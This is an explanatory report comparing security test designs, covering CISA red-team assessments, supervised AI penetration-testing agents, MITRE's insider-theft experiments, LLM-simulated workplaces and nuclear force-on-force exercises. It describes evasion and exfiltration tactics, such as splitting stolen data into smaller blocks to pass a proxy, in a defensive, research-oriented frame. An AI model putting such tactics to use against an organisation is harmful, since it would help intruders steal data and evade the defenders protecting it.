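The competition also exposed detection gaps that the organisers' rehearsal had missed. Before the event, the organisers tried out their planned attacks and wrote detection rules for the two open-source products. With these rules, the products caught every planned attack. During the competition, the teams were trying to avoid detection and used 32 attack techniques, 11 of which raised no alert in any of the seven configurations that the researchers evaluated.

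The researchers examined three teams' attacks in detail and judged between 68% and 95% of the alerts from Wazuh, an open-source product, to be false alarms. One commercial product raised none, but the commercial products missed more attacks.

The eight successes out of 12 don't show how a real company would fare, because the organisers had planted weaknesses in the network and switched off automatic blocking, so the products could raise alerts but not stop anyone. The teams could also see the alerts almost as they happened and change their approach, which real intruders usually can't do. These conditions were the same for everyone, so they affect comparisons between teams or products less than judgements about how secure such a network is.

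The results also show why it helps to let testers follow the whole route from foothold to target. The team that reached the controller unaided had focused on getting there rather than staying hidden, and it came last for stealth in the office part of the competition. An organisation that tested only the office network might have dismissed that team as clumsy.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents, which choose and run commands on their own, make repeated tests much cheaper. In early 2025, Happe and Cito placed an agent built on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o models inside a practice network. In each of six two-hour runs, it took over at least one user account, at an average cost of about $17 per account. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reported a harder trial on a live university network of about 8,000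 machines. Ten professionals and several agents attacked it using student-level accounts issued by the university. One version of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $59 an hour, roughly the price of a professional, and came second overall. An $18-an-hour version came seventh and beat half of the professionals. Newer models have since replaced those used in both experiments, so today's agents are probably better testers than these results suggest.

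The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for a 16-hour run, while each professional received $2,000 for one attempt, so an organisation can afford many more trials with ARTEMIS. Fifty-nine runs would cost about $17,000 and, if they were independent and all failed, would lower the upper bound in the table to 5%.

Repeated runs of one agent are not independent, though. Happe and Cito stopped after six because the last two had turned up no new accounts or leads. The hourly prices also cover only the use of the AI models, not human supervision. A member of Lin and colleagues' team watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial measured how well the agents found weaknesses but not whether defenders would have caught the agents.

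An organisation could learn more from repeated runs by varying the foothold. Instead of starting 50 runs from one account, it could start them from the accounts of 50 employees in different jobs, as the Dropbox researchers did in their simulations. That would show which jobs give an intruder the shortest route to the target, and the results would depend less on one foothold being typical.

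## What realism is lost, and when does it matter?

Starting inside makes a test less realistic, and people who dislike the results can use that to dismiss them. They may complain that the testers cheated, started somewhere no real attacker would, or knew more than any outsider could. These complaints are sometimes justified. Several published tests by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, help show when, because its testers usually have to find their own way in.

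### The organisation let the testers in

The most blunt complaint is that testers who were given their access have proved nothing. CISA's recent test of a water utility is a good case for examining this. The agency ran it at the same time as a test of a government-sector organisation, and published both results in August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that three of the utility's employees clicked on a malicious link, and that the defenders isolated their computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The testers had lost their access, so the utility's contacts for the test gave them another internal machine, to match the access they would have had if nobody had noticed them.

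According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the contacts ran the testers' software on a machine with no special privileges. From there, the testers found an unencrypted password for an account with rights over a domain controller and used it to take over the utility's Windows network.

The utility helped the testers get in, but nobody planted the password they found. Any intruder with similar access could have found it too, and the utility can remove it even if it thinks the test was unfair.

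The complaint is fair if someone uses the result to judge the whole attack. The Hacker News writes that both organisations were fully compromised, which is accurate but could mislead someone who reads no further. The government-sector organisation never detected the testers, while the utility removed them within 20 minutes and then let them back in.

Even a much more contrived test can show how data could be stolen. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes an assessment in which the testers followed their main attack with 13 actions meant to provoke a response. In one, they tried to send a gigabyte of fake sensitive data out of the network. A proxy, a server that relays web traffic, probably blocked the first attempt. The testers then split the data into 100-megabyte blocks, which got through, and the defenders reacted only hours later. A real thief would not try to provoke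 the defenders, but the organisation still learned that a thief could get past its proxy by sending smaller files.

### Someone chose the foothold

A real attacker might have landed somewhere other than the machine the control team picked, and the starting point can greatly affect how far an attacker gets. In 2023, CISA tested a large federal agency without warning, and its testers got in by two routes. The first was an unpatched web server in a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system for servers. The testers took over that whole part and kept their access for months, but they could not get into the Windows network because they had no passwords for it.

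Meanwhile, they phished an employee and gained control of a Windows workstation. From there they could open a shared drive, where they found a file of administrators' passwords left by a former employee. They eventually controlled the agency's entire Windows network and moved into a partner organisation.

A foothold is not necessarily typical just because testers had to break in to get it. If a control team had granted only the Solaris server, the agency might have wrongly concluded that its Windows network was well protected. Testers who had broken into that server and stopped there would have reached the same conclusion.

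Attackers can also use a poor foothold to get a better one. CISA (2023) describes a test of a large organisation with many sites, in which the testers used phishing to get into two workstations. From one of them, they copied the directory of users and machines and looked up which ordinary users had administrator rights on an important server. They then phished those users, and one ran the file they sent. A control team could imitate this by letting testers name the kind of employee they would target next and then giving the testers that employee's level of access.

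The control team can also choose a first foothold that resembles what attackers usually get. In both of CISA's 2024 reports, the testers aimed their phishing at employees who regularly dealt with outsiders. Such an employee's computer is easier to justify as a starting point than a spare laptop. In a simulated-insider test, the choice of job matters more than the choice of machine, and the organisation has to ask whether an adversary would want to recruit the person who holds that job.

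### The defenders had no break-in to notice

A break-in often leaves traces that a test starting with a working login does not produce. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the water utility's security software raised a medium-severity alert each time one of the three employees ran the malicious file. If the test had started with a login, the utility would not have learned how quickly its defenders respond to such alerts.

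Early traces can also lead defenders to later ones. In the test from November 2024, the testers got in through a web shell that someone else had left on a server. They considered it so dangerous that they reported it to the organisation, whose defenders did not know the warning came from a test. The defenders began searching, found much of the testers' activity on the Linux machines, and over several weeks reduced the testers' access to four machines. In a test that starts inside, the defenders have no point of entry to investigate, so they may perform worse than they would in a real attack.

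However, skipping the break-in loses little realism if nobody would have noticed it. In the same test, security software stopped a phishing attack and raised an alert, which CISA says the defenders never read. At the government-sector organisation in 2026, thousands of false alarms hid the alerts that the testers caused. The testers were reading the security team's email and could tell that nobody was responding. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the testers' programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. But an organisation can't know whether its defenders would notice a break-in until somebody tries one.

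The control team can preserve some of the traces by using an accomplice clicker, as the utility did, instead of handing over a password. The test still leaves out the phishing email and the chance that an employee would have reported it.

This objection is weaker for a simulated-insider test, because an employee who logs in as usual has not broken in, so a login alert would make the test less realistic.

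### The new account looks odd

An account created for a test can distort the results if the defenders recognise it. They may watch it more closely than they would a real employee's account, and the organisation's defences will look better than they are. Or they may decide it's only a test account and ignore it, which helps the testers. Norges Bank warns of both, and advises control teams how to make the account look ordinary.

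A typical mistake, it says, is to create the account in the tester's real name. A quick internet search would show the defenders that their new colleague works in the security industry, and they may guess that a test is coming. The control team should invent a common name, check on sites such as LinkedIn that it doesn't belong to a security specialist, and keep the testing firm's name out of the paperwork. These measures prevent the defenders from paying the account extra attention.

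The control team should also create the account through the normal procedure for a new employee, with a plausible department, manager and group memberships. This reduces bias in both directions, because defenders may either become suspicious of an account without these details or dismiss it as a test account.

Another option is to revive the account of someone who has just left. This may help because the account has a history, which a new account lacks however convincing its name is. In the November 2024 test, the defenders discovered that the testers had stolen an administrator's key because someone was using it at unusual times and for unusually long periods. They could tell only because they knew how the key was normally used. This kind of detection has little chance to work in a test that relies on a new account, which has no normal pattern of use. However, former colleagues may wonder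 why the owner of a revived account is still logging in.

If the testers need several accounts, Norges Bank wants different people to request them at different times and for different departments. Otherwise, defenders who catch one account can find the rest by searching for accounts with the same features. That would make the defenders look better than they are, because a real intruder's stolen accounts would usually have no such connection, and the defenders would have to find each one separately.

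Laptops need the same care. Norges Bank reports that organisations have shipped equipment to the testing firm's address under the firm's name. It suggests using the account's invented name and an address that nobody can connect with the firm.

Norges Bank bases this advice on experience and gives no figures for how often defenders recognise a test account. An organisation can check this for its own test by asking the defenders afterwards whether they noticed the account and what they thought it was.

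### The testers knew too much

Officials raised this objection in a 2015 public dispute over airport security. Undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had tried to carry weapons and fake explosives past airport screeners. Fortune (2015), citing ABC News, reported that the screeners missed them in 67 of 70 trials. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners who searched him failed to identify the fake explosive taped to his back.

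The Washington Times (2015) reported that department officials played down the results by implying that the conditions were unrealistic because the testers were trained to get around security. Good Morning America recalled that John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration, had made a similar argument in 2013, when he called its red team "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screening procedures were.

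John Roth, the department's inspector general, whose office ran the 2015 tests, rejected this explanation. He described the testers in written testimony to a Senate committee as auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Roth (2015) repeated this to a House committee in November and added that the tests had covered eight airports. The figure of 67 comes only from the press because the detailed results are classified, but the description of the testers is official.

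The testers' knowledge determines which attackers the result applies to. If an untrained auditor can get a fake bomb past the screeners, many other people could too, but fewer could if it takes an expert in the procedures. An organisation should be more reassured when well-informed testers fail than when uninformed ones do.

Pistole's description of the red team would also fit a dishonest screener, who knows the procedures from following them at work. A simulated insider therefore needs this knowledge for the test to be realistic. In an assumed-breach test, the complaint is stronger if the control team told the tester more than a stranger could have found out.

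### The testers had too little time and too many rules

The limits that leg-ups compensate for can also make an organisation look safer than it is. Norges Bank says the two most significant are the short duration of a test and the testers' ignorance of the organisation's security controls.

In 2022, CISA's testers had about three months to test an organisation with many sites, and they ran out of time before reaching either of their two targets. They had worked out what CISA calls a "seemingly viable plan" to reach one. A multifactor authentication prompt blocked them from reaching the other, and they had no time left to look for a way around it.

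In the November 2024 test, the testers didn't know how the organisation's industrial equipment was connected, and they never found a route to the network that controlled it. They reached the dashboard of an alarm-monitoring system but didn't pursue this because they had little time left. An employee who operated the equipment would presumably have known where it was connected.

At the federal agency, the testers could not cross from the Solaris servers to the Windows network. CISA thinks a real adversary could probably have done so eventually, by continuing to try weak passwords against many accounts or by using passwords stolen elsewhere.

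Testers also have duties that real attackers don't. When CISA's testers found a web shell, they reported it, which a real attacker would not have done, and the report led the defenders to start tracking the testers' own activity. The defenders did this so well that the testers and their contacts in the organisation eventually agreed that the defenders should report what they saw but not block it. The test therefore became artificial partway through, even though the testers had broken in themselves rather than being given access.

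A granted foothold doesn't necessarily make up for these limits. Giving testers a laptop on the first day saves them the months that a real attacker might spend getting in, but it doesn't give them extra months to study the payment system or wait for an administrator to make a mistake. A test can therefore make entry easier than it would be for a real attacker and still restrict the rest of the attack too much.

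### What CISA's testers learned on the way in

The organisation with many sites had more than three million internet addresses in scope for the 2022 test, and the testers found nothing easy to exploit on any of them. CISA notes that the organisation regularly commissions penetration tests and fixes the problems found. The testers had to use phishing instead. They exchanged friendly emails with some of their seven targets and invited them to a virtual meeting, whose page had a button that downloaded a malicious file. The testers gained access through two of the seven.

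The organisation learned that its internet-facing systems were well secured and that an outsider could get around them by being patient and polite. It would have learned neither if it had given the testers a laptop to start from. It would still have discovered its most serious problem, which was that the defenders detected nothing during the main attack and missed most of what the testers did afterwards to get their attention.

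The web shell in the November 2024 test led to a finding about management. The security team had warned managers that the server ran outdated software with a known flaw, and the managers had accepted the risk. The team then invited outside researchers to report weaknesses, and one of them exploited the flaw and probably left the web shell behind. This persuaded the managers to support a fix, but the security team set the new protective filter to monitor attacks without blocking them. Testers who began from an employee's laptop might never have touched this server, and would have had little reason to ask why it was still vulnerable.

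CISA's testers got into the federal agency through a flaw that it had left unpatched for three months. They told their contacts as soon as they had used the flaw, but the agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. This was a real danger, because CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw.

In 2026, the government-sector organisation had a web application that still used its default passwords. The testers used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. If they had been given a workstation at the start, they would have been in the same position but would not have found the application.

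These cases can't show how often a break-in teaches an organisation something important, because CISA has published few such reports and tested most of these organisations at their request. But in each case the testers found a specific problem that the organisation could fix, such as a default password or a slow patching process, and that they would probably have missed if they had been given access at the start.

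### What each design can answer

The table compares full-chain tests, which start outside, with the two kinds that start inside.

| Question | Full-chain test | Assumed-breach test | Simulated-insider test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider get in? | Yes, within the testers' time and rules | No | No |
| Do the defenders notice the break-in? | Yes | Partly, if someone runs the testers' file | No |
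| How far can an intruder get once inside? | Only if the testers get in | Yes, from the footholds tried | Partly, if the tester goes beyond the job's normal access |
| Do the defenders notice an intruder moving around? | Only if the testers get in | Yes, if the testers hide and the defenders don't know about the test | Partly, since an insider may not need to move |
| How much can an employee take with normal access? | No | No | Yes, for the job tested |
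| Would an employee agree to help a thief? | No | No | No |

No single design can answer every question an organisation is likely to have, and none of the three can answer the last one. An organisation that can afford only one test should choose the one that examines what it knows least about. If it has tested its outer defences every year but never what is behind them, it will probably learn most from an assumed-breach test. If it fears theft by its own staff, neither test that imitates an outsider is a good substitute for a simulated-insider test.

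The water utility's test shows the advantage of combining designs. The attempted break-in showed that its defenders responded quickly. Testing from granted access revealed the unencrypted password and, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a route to every employee's email through the connection between the utility's own systems and its cloud services. If CISA had stopped after the defenders' quick response, the utility would have received an excellent result without learning about the password.

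Running the assumed-breach part in the same continuous test as earlier stages can make the defenders' response less realistic. The utility's defenders caught three infected computers, and later caught the testers again on a gateway machine near the industrial control systems. The earlier detections may have made them more alert. To find out how they would do on a normal day, the utility could run the assumed-breach part months later, from a different machine.

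A simulated-insider test has to be run separately, because the tester must behave like an employee from the start. If the same people carry out all the tests, they should do this one last, following NIST's advice to test from outside first.

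## How does a real insider differ from an intruder using an employee's account?

A tester who logs in with an employee's password still lacks much of what makes a dishonest employee dangerous. In *Chimera*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) call an outsider who uses stolen credentials a masquerader, and an employee who abuses their own access a malicious insider. Unlike the malicious insider, the masquerader doesn't know the organisation well and often has to copy the account owner's habits to stay unnoticed.

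### What a password leaves out

The developer in the earlier example knows where the source code is. She may also know what the company monitors, because she works with the people who do the monitoring or once set off an alarm by accident.

A real insider also has a legitimate reason to be on the network. If the security team calls to ask why her account opened an unusual folder, she can say she was fixing a bug, which may even be true, and the answer can make her look innocent. If an intruder has been using her account, she will say it wasn't her, which can expose the intruder.

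A real insider, such as a developer, has colleagues who trust her, so they answer her questions and approve her requests. In one of the thefts that Yu and colleagues simulate, an employee first recruits colleagues to help with access, then asks administrators for more. An outsider could try this by email from a stolen account, but would have to sound like someone the recipients know, whereas the developer can ask in person. She is also inside the building, near rooms and equipment that a password wouldn't open.

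A real insider may not need to break any rules, whereas an intruder breaks one by logging in to an employee's account. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) points out that malicious insiders can usually gather sensitive information with the privileges their employer gave them. Intrusion detection and log audits mostly look for people who break rules or try to.

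But an employee has problems that an intruder doesn't. Young, Memory and colleagues note in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that insiders have to keep doing their jobs, because people would soon notice if they stopped. An insider who wants to steal for months has to stay employed for that long. The ordinary work hides the theft, but if the company finds something, it knows whom to question, whereas an intruder may be in another country.

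### The same task with two motives

Caputo and colleagues work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE's researchers have studied insider theft since 2002 and first built a detection program called Elicit, according to *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009). *Cyber Security and Insider Threat* (Caputo, 2009) reports that Elicit detected red teams on 16 of 19 days and flagged about 23 users a day, which took an analyst roughly four hours to check.

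That work led the team to ask how a malicious employee's use of information differs from an honest colleague's. They could not answer this from existing evidence, because companies that had suffered a theft were reluctant to share their records and few case studies described the thief's computer use in enough detail. So in 2008, the team ran an experiment with MITRE's own staff.

Caputo and colleagues recruited 61 people, including administrative, technical and managerial staff, and randomly assigned each to play a benign or a malicious employee. In both roles, the employee was short of money and had to research the same topic on the organisation's internal network and the internet. The benign employees were gathering material for an important project team and could earn a promotion. The malicious ones had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere, on condition that they brought inside information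 about a sensitive contract.

The team could not ask the control group to avoid malicious behavior without giving away what the study was about, so it told everyone that it was testing software against keystroke logging. This also gave participants a reason to agree to monitoring. The person who ran the sessions did not know the hypotheses either. The team excluded a few people who had not done the task properly and a few who had guessed its purpose. Caputo lists 25 benign and 26 malicious participants.

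Each participant had ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop and handed in the results on a CD. The malicious participants ran more searches, downloaded as many documents as they could find and tended to keep them whole, a style Caputo and colleagues call "grab and go". The malicious group handed in 375 megabytes on average. The benign group averaged 69, because they gathered less and spent time organising it. Only the malicious group showed significant signs of trying to avoid the monitoring.

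Random assignment makes it likely that the role caused the difference. The sizes are less reliable because a few very large hauls can greatly raise an average across 26 people. The pattern may also apply only to some thieves. Everyone had the same topic, biosecurity, regardless of their job, so most of them were probably looking for material they did not already have. An employee sent by an adversary to steal another team's work would be in the same position, but a developer who steals her own code has little to search for and might copy a single folder.

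Participants would not allow monitoring software on their own computers, so the team lent them separate laptops. This was another limitation, because the software recorded the thefts without the ordinary work that normally surrounds real thefts and makes them hard to find.

### Stealing from a live network

In 2018, MITRE ran a larger experiment in which 150 employees working on-site searched for and collected sensitive information on a live corporate network, but did not take any of it out. In 2021, 150 employees did the same task from home because of the pandemic, and they also had to send the information out without getting caught.

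MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups in the 2021 experiment. The benign group sent internal information to a government customer, as if this were part of their job. The malicious group had an almost identical scenario but sent the information to a competitor. The third group also had the malicious scenario, but its members had deep expertise in attacking and defending computer systems.

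Sensors recorded what the participants did on their computers during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, which produced over 10 terabytes of data. The participants also explained their decisions in interviews and questionnaires. The extra weeks let the researchers compare each person's theft with that person's normal work, which made up for the main weakness of the 2008 experiment. However, the benign group had no matching set of experts, so any difference between the experts and the benign group could be due to skill as easily as intent.

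The researchers used the interviews and questionnaires to identify 24 techniques for getting data out and 76 for evading detection. MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, updated in 2026, sorts the 76 into 14 types and divides the 24 into 13 techniques and 11 sub-techniques. MITRE reserves the full list for people who run insider risk programmes. Some evasion techniques delayed discovery or pointed away from the person responsible, and others made the activity look innocent if somebody noticed it. Looking innocent matters a lot to an employee, who will still be at work when people start asking questions.

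Many of the techniques malicious insiders used did not break any rule or policy, according to MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). Other staff used some of them every day for legitimate work. The logs recorded many of the transfers, but the malicious ones were difficult to tell from the rest. MITRE concludes that looking for exfiltration alone is unlikely to be of much use, and that organisations should concentrate on what employees do beforehand.

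At that earlier stage, malicious employees did search for and collect information differently from benign employees with the same task. The researchers found this in 2023 when they combined the 2018 and 2021 data, which covered 8,626 different computer activities. Most of the warning signs worked for both on-site and remote staff, which is encouraging because the two experiments took place three years apart and only one included sending data out. Most also required data from the employee's own computer, so an organisation that monitors only its network would miss them.

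The researchers then tested whether the order of activities helps identify malicious participants. They generated 5,957,005 sequences from 8,000 activities they had already identified as warning signs, and only 13 sequences looked potentially useful. With so many candidates, a few could stand out by chance, so those 13 need testing on new people. MITRE advises organisations to look for risky activities that occur together, in any order, though it does not yet know how close together in time they should be.

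The order of actions is more useful for catching intruders than insiders, because each of an intruder's steps makes the next one possible. For example, an intruder can't use an administrator's password before stealing it. Dropbox's Hopper relied on this kind of dependence between logins. An employee who already has access can gather files in almost any order.

MITRE also reports that three common approaches did not help to detect insiders: anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour; data loss prevention software, which is meant to stop sensitive data from leaving; and frameworks that describe external attackers. One possible reason is that the benign employees in the experiment were also sending internal data out, so an alarm that responds to unusual transfers would go off for both groups. This makes the test hard for a detector but fair, since many employees at real companies send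 files to customers.

MITRE's results may still improve. In the 2026 update, MITRE says it is still comparing the interviews with the logs to find which recorded behaviours best reveal malicious exfiltration.

### Scripted thieves in real records

An experiment with 150 employees takes a lot of organising, and each participant provides only one theft. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Skaion found a way to make many more test cases by writing fictional thefts into the records of real people's work.

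In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) describe the method in theatrical terms. They script each test case as an episode of a fictional crime series and convert the characters' actions into timed computer events. They then cast real users whose jobs and activities suit the roles, and blend the fictional events into those users' records. They can create a new test case by reusing the script with a different cast or in a different period.

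Young and colleagues report how detectors performed on data of this kind, in a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The records covered 5,500 users at a large corporation from September 2012 to April 2013. A red team from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon, inserted 27 thefts, frauds and other attacks based on 13 scenarios. The detectors' builders did not know what to expect. Their software ranked each user's activity on each day by how suspicious it looked. Depending on the month, the combined detectors had a 72% to 90% chance of ranking a random malicious day as more suspicious than a random normal one.

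In October 2012, the red team twice inserted a scenario in which three employees worked together, using different people each time. The fictional events made up about half a percent of each person's activity that month, and about 0.0003% of everything recorded. The best detector still ranked a malicious day 17th in one case and 13th in the other, out of roughly 150,000, so an analyst working down the list would have reached the conspirators quickly. But Young and colleagues only knew which detector was best after seeing the answers, and the best one varied from month to month.

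These results seem to contradict MITRE's view that anomaly detection doesn't help. Part of the explanation may be that a script adds the theft to a full day's work, so the cast member looks busier than usual, and an anomaly detector can flag that. A real thief might neglect some other work that day, or steal files while using them for a legitimate purpose. MITRE also compared malicious employees with honest ones doing the same task, whereas Young and colleagues compared them with everyone.

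Scripted insiders are a good way to test whether a detector can find a known kind of theft among the real work of thousands of people. They can't show whether the script matches how real thieves behave. They also don't test whether colleagues would become suspicious, since nobody at the corporation ever met the fictional thief.

Young and colleagues also limited each script to a month, and cite a CERT finding that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less time. The other third probably includes many of the most patient thieves. Young and colleagues warn that an insider who changes behaviour gradually can make malicious activity look normal, and a month-long test is poorly suited to catching this.

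### A workforce of language models

In Chimera, Yu and colleagues use AI agents built on a large language model to play all 20 people in a simulated workplace, including the honest employees. Each employee has a job, a personality and a daily schedule. They hold meetings, email one another and write code, and some have instructions to steal or sabotage while carrying on with their normal work. The researchers simulated a month at a game developer, a financial firm and a medical institution, and collected about 25 billion log entries.

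Chimera's 15 attack scenarios include six with malicious insiders and four with masqueraders, so an organisation could use the simulation to check whether its detectors catch an intruder in an employee's account but miss a malicious employee. Jiongchi Yu told Help Net Security, in *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat*, that organisations can reproduce their own systems and hierarchy in Chimera without the data leaving their premises.

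Yu and colleagues tested four existing detectors on the simulated companies, using a score that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on an older artificial dataset from CERT, and between 0.69 and 0.82 on Chimera's data. When the researchers trained the detectors on the CERT data and tested them on Chimera's, three of the four labelled every case as an attack.

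Those three were right 30% of the time, which implies that 30% of the test cases were attacks. The proportion would be tiny at a real company, which greatly changes what the scores mean. On the medical data, the best detector caught 78% of attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. If 30% of the cases were attacks, it must have raised false alarms for 5% to 6% of the innocent ones. At that rate, the 150,000 days of activity that Young and colleagues analysed in one month would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Chimera is therefore better suited to comparing detectors than to predicting how well one would work in practice.

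Five security experts rated samples of log entries for realism and gave Chimera an average of 4.20 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for records of a competition between university students and 1.78 for the CERT data, which consists largely of meaningless text. But a convincing email is only weak evidence that the simulated thief makes the choices a human thief would. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) concede in an earlier version of their paper, *Chimera*, that people still had to build the attack workflows by hand, and that the system "still falls short of realistic and intelligent simulation".

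The choice of model also affected how the employees behaved. Those played by GPT-4o exchanged about eight times as many internal messages as those played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Employees played by DeepSeek V3 worked until 22:47 on average, apparently because they got stuck revising documents over and over. All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

The simulation and the live experiments support different views of working hours as a warning sign. Yu suggested to Help Net Security that irregular hours might be a warning sign that applies across organisations. MITRE advises against using working hours as a sign of insider risk unless they are extreme. MITRE's advice deserves more weight because it comes from studying real employees, who have many innocent reasons to work late.

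### Would a real thief do the same?

MITRE's volunteers faced no punishment if the defenders caught them. The researchers told them what to steal, and no adversary had recruited them. Some of the findings are still valid despite these conditions.

The most reliable finding is that employees could get sensitive data out without breaking a rule, because this depends more on the organisation's policies and systems than on the thief's state of mind. If a volunteer with little at stake could find a way in a week, a real thief with more time and a stronger motive could too. The 24 exfiltration techniques are best read as a minimum for one network in 2021, since a recruited employee might know others or learn them from the adversary.

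The techniques were hard to spot because honest staff did the same things in their ordinary work, and that overlap should also exist when the thief is a spy rather than a volunteer.

Real thieves may not search as the volunteers did. Someone who risks prison might copy a few files a week for a year, but the participants in 2008 had ten hours and no reason to hold back, so an organisation should not set an alarm between 69 and 375 megabytes. The more general finding, that thieves collect material while honest employees work on it, is more plausible, because someone who steals documents for another person doesn't need to understand them. MITRE's later experiments also found differences in how malicious employees searched for and collected material.

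AI assistants may be making even that difference less useful. An honest employee can now ask an assistant to open and summarise hundreds of documents, which could look like "grab and go". A thief can use the same tool to sort through stolen documents. MITRE (2026) lists forthcoming research on how insiders could use AI to avoid detection and how organisations can monitor "AI Employees".

The result about sequences applies to tasks that lasted about a week. It is a good reason not to buy a detector that relies on one fixed order of events, but a theft lasting a year might still follow a recognisable sequence.

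The volunteers had agreed to be monitored, so they may also have been more careful than a thief who thinks nobody is watching. But they faced no punishment, which could have made them more careless. Nobody knows which effect was stronger, so the experiments can't show how often real thieves would use each technique or how many would make mistakes.

These experiments also cannot show how many employees would agree to steal, because that decision was written into the scripts. In the 2008 experiment, the malicious participants had already accepted the new job and its conditions when they began. They could not refuse, report the offer or change their minds halfway through. An employee acting under threat might do any of these, or make a deliberate mistake in the hope that somebody would notice.

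The experiments also provide little evidence of what colleagues would notice. In 2021, the only year in which participants sent data out, they were all working from home, so no colleague nearby could see an unfamiliar document on their screen or ask why they seemed nervous.

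## How do nuclear security exercises represent insiders?

Unlike MITRE's experiments, US nuclear regulation starts with an armed group attacking a plant and includes an employee's help among the group's resources.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, defines the design basis threat, the strongest attack that a plant's own security must be able to defeat. To check that plants can defeat it, the NRC runs force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to reach vital equipment and the plant's guards try to stop it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the agency inspects every site this way every three years.

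### Passive, active and internal

Section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations outlines the threat publicly. In the text in force on 16 July 2026, available in the government's online edition (eCFR, *Purpose and scope*), the attackers have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which can be passive, active or both. A passive insider provides information, while an active one might "facilitate entrance and exit, disable alarms and communications, participate in violent attack".

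The rule also lists "An internal threat" separately from the armed attack, without explaining the term. The phrase presumably covers an employee who acts without an outside group. The rule doesn't mention a conspiracy between employees but may cover one, since neither phrase limits the number of insiders. The wording is the same for sabotage, which power reactors must prevent, and for theft, which matters at plants that handle weapons-usable material.

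The details of how nuclear security exercises represent insiders are secret. The NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a public guide for reactor operators, refers readers to a non-public guide for advice on active and passive insiders. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* notes that a 2007 revision made the insider threat "more flexible in scope", which could mean more insiders, fewer, or a number that varies by site.

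Regulators used to assume that attackers would have less help from insiders. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, they assumed three attackers and one passive insider, who could describe the plant to the attackers but not join the assault.

*Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) gives two cases that show why regulators worry about insiders. In 2007, four gunmen spent 45 minutes inside South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear site. They got past its security so easily that Kirkham and Kuperman suspect they had inside information, which would be passive help. Between 2002 and 2008, an American suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda worked at five US nuclear plants after passing background checks. He is not known to have helped anyone, but he had the access to do so.

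### How inspectors plan an attack

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) described an inspection in three phases. First, analysts worked with the plant's security and engineering staff to identify target sets, which are combinations of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core. Inspectors then spent a week at the plant, testing its intrusion detectors and working through possible attacks in table-top drills. The mock attacks took place in the final phase.

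The table-top drills take place on a model of the plant. They cover the number of defenders, their positions and their planned responses, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. Inspectors use this information, the security plan and earlier inspection reports to design attacks on the plant's likely weak points.

The people who carry out the mock attack come from outside the plant. In 2009 they were guards from various nuclear plants, and a private security company managed them. They would have known how nuclear plants are generally defended, but much of what they knew about a particular plant must have come from the inspectors' planning.

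In the NRC's exercises, the attackers follow a plan based on information that an outsider would struggle to get. This has much the same effect as giving them a passive insider, though the NRC doesn't describe it that way. Penetration testers who receive helpful information on the first day have a similar advantage.

A nuclear security exercise can show how much an insider's information helps an attacker, but not whether an employee could collect it unnoticed, because the exercise in effect begins after the information has been collected. The NRC's guide on insiders mentions photocopying sensitive documents, photographing security systems, mapping routes in and out, and learning the shift rotation.

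The plant also knows the exercise is coming. In 2009 it had 8 to 12 weeks' notice, because it needed one set of guards for the exercise and another to protect the site during it. Advance notice is sensible when people are carrying mock weapons around a nuclear plant, but it means the exercise can't test whether anyone would notice a colleague's odd behaviour on an ordinary day.

The results are more informative about well-briefed outsiders than about insiders. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC carried out 23 of these inspections in 2012, and that the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set in only one exercise. This is more reassuring because the attackers' plan drew on the plant's own documents, but it shows little about an attack in which an insider switches off the alarms.

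### Does anyone play the active insider?

The NRC's public documents don't explain how its exercises represent insiders. Its backgrounder and its answers to common questions describe the mock attackers and the guards, but not an insider who opens a door for the attackers or disables an alarm. The Inspector General's outline of the three phases doesn't mention such a role either. This is weak evidence that the role doesn't exist, because the NRC keeps the details of the exercises secret and probably wouldn't mention the role even if it did.

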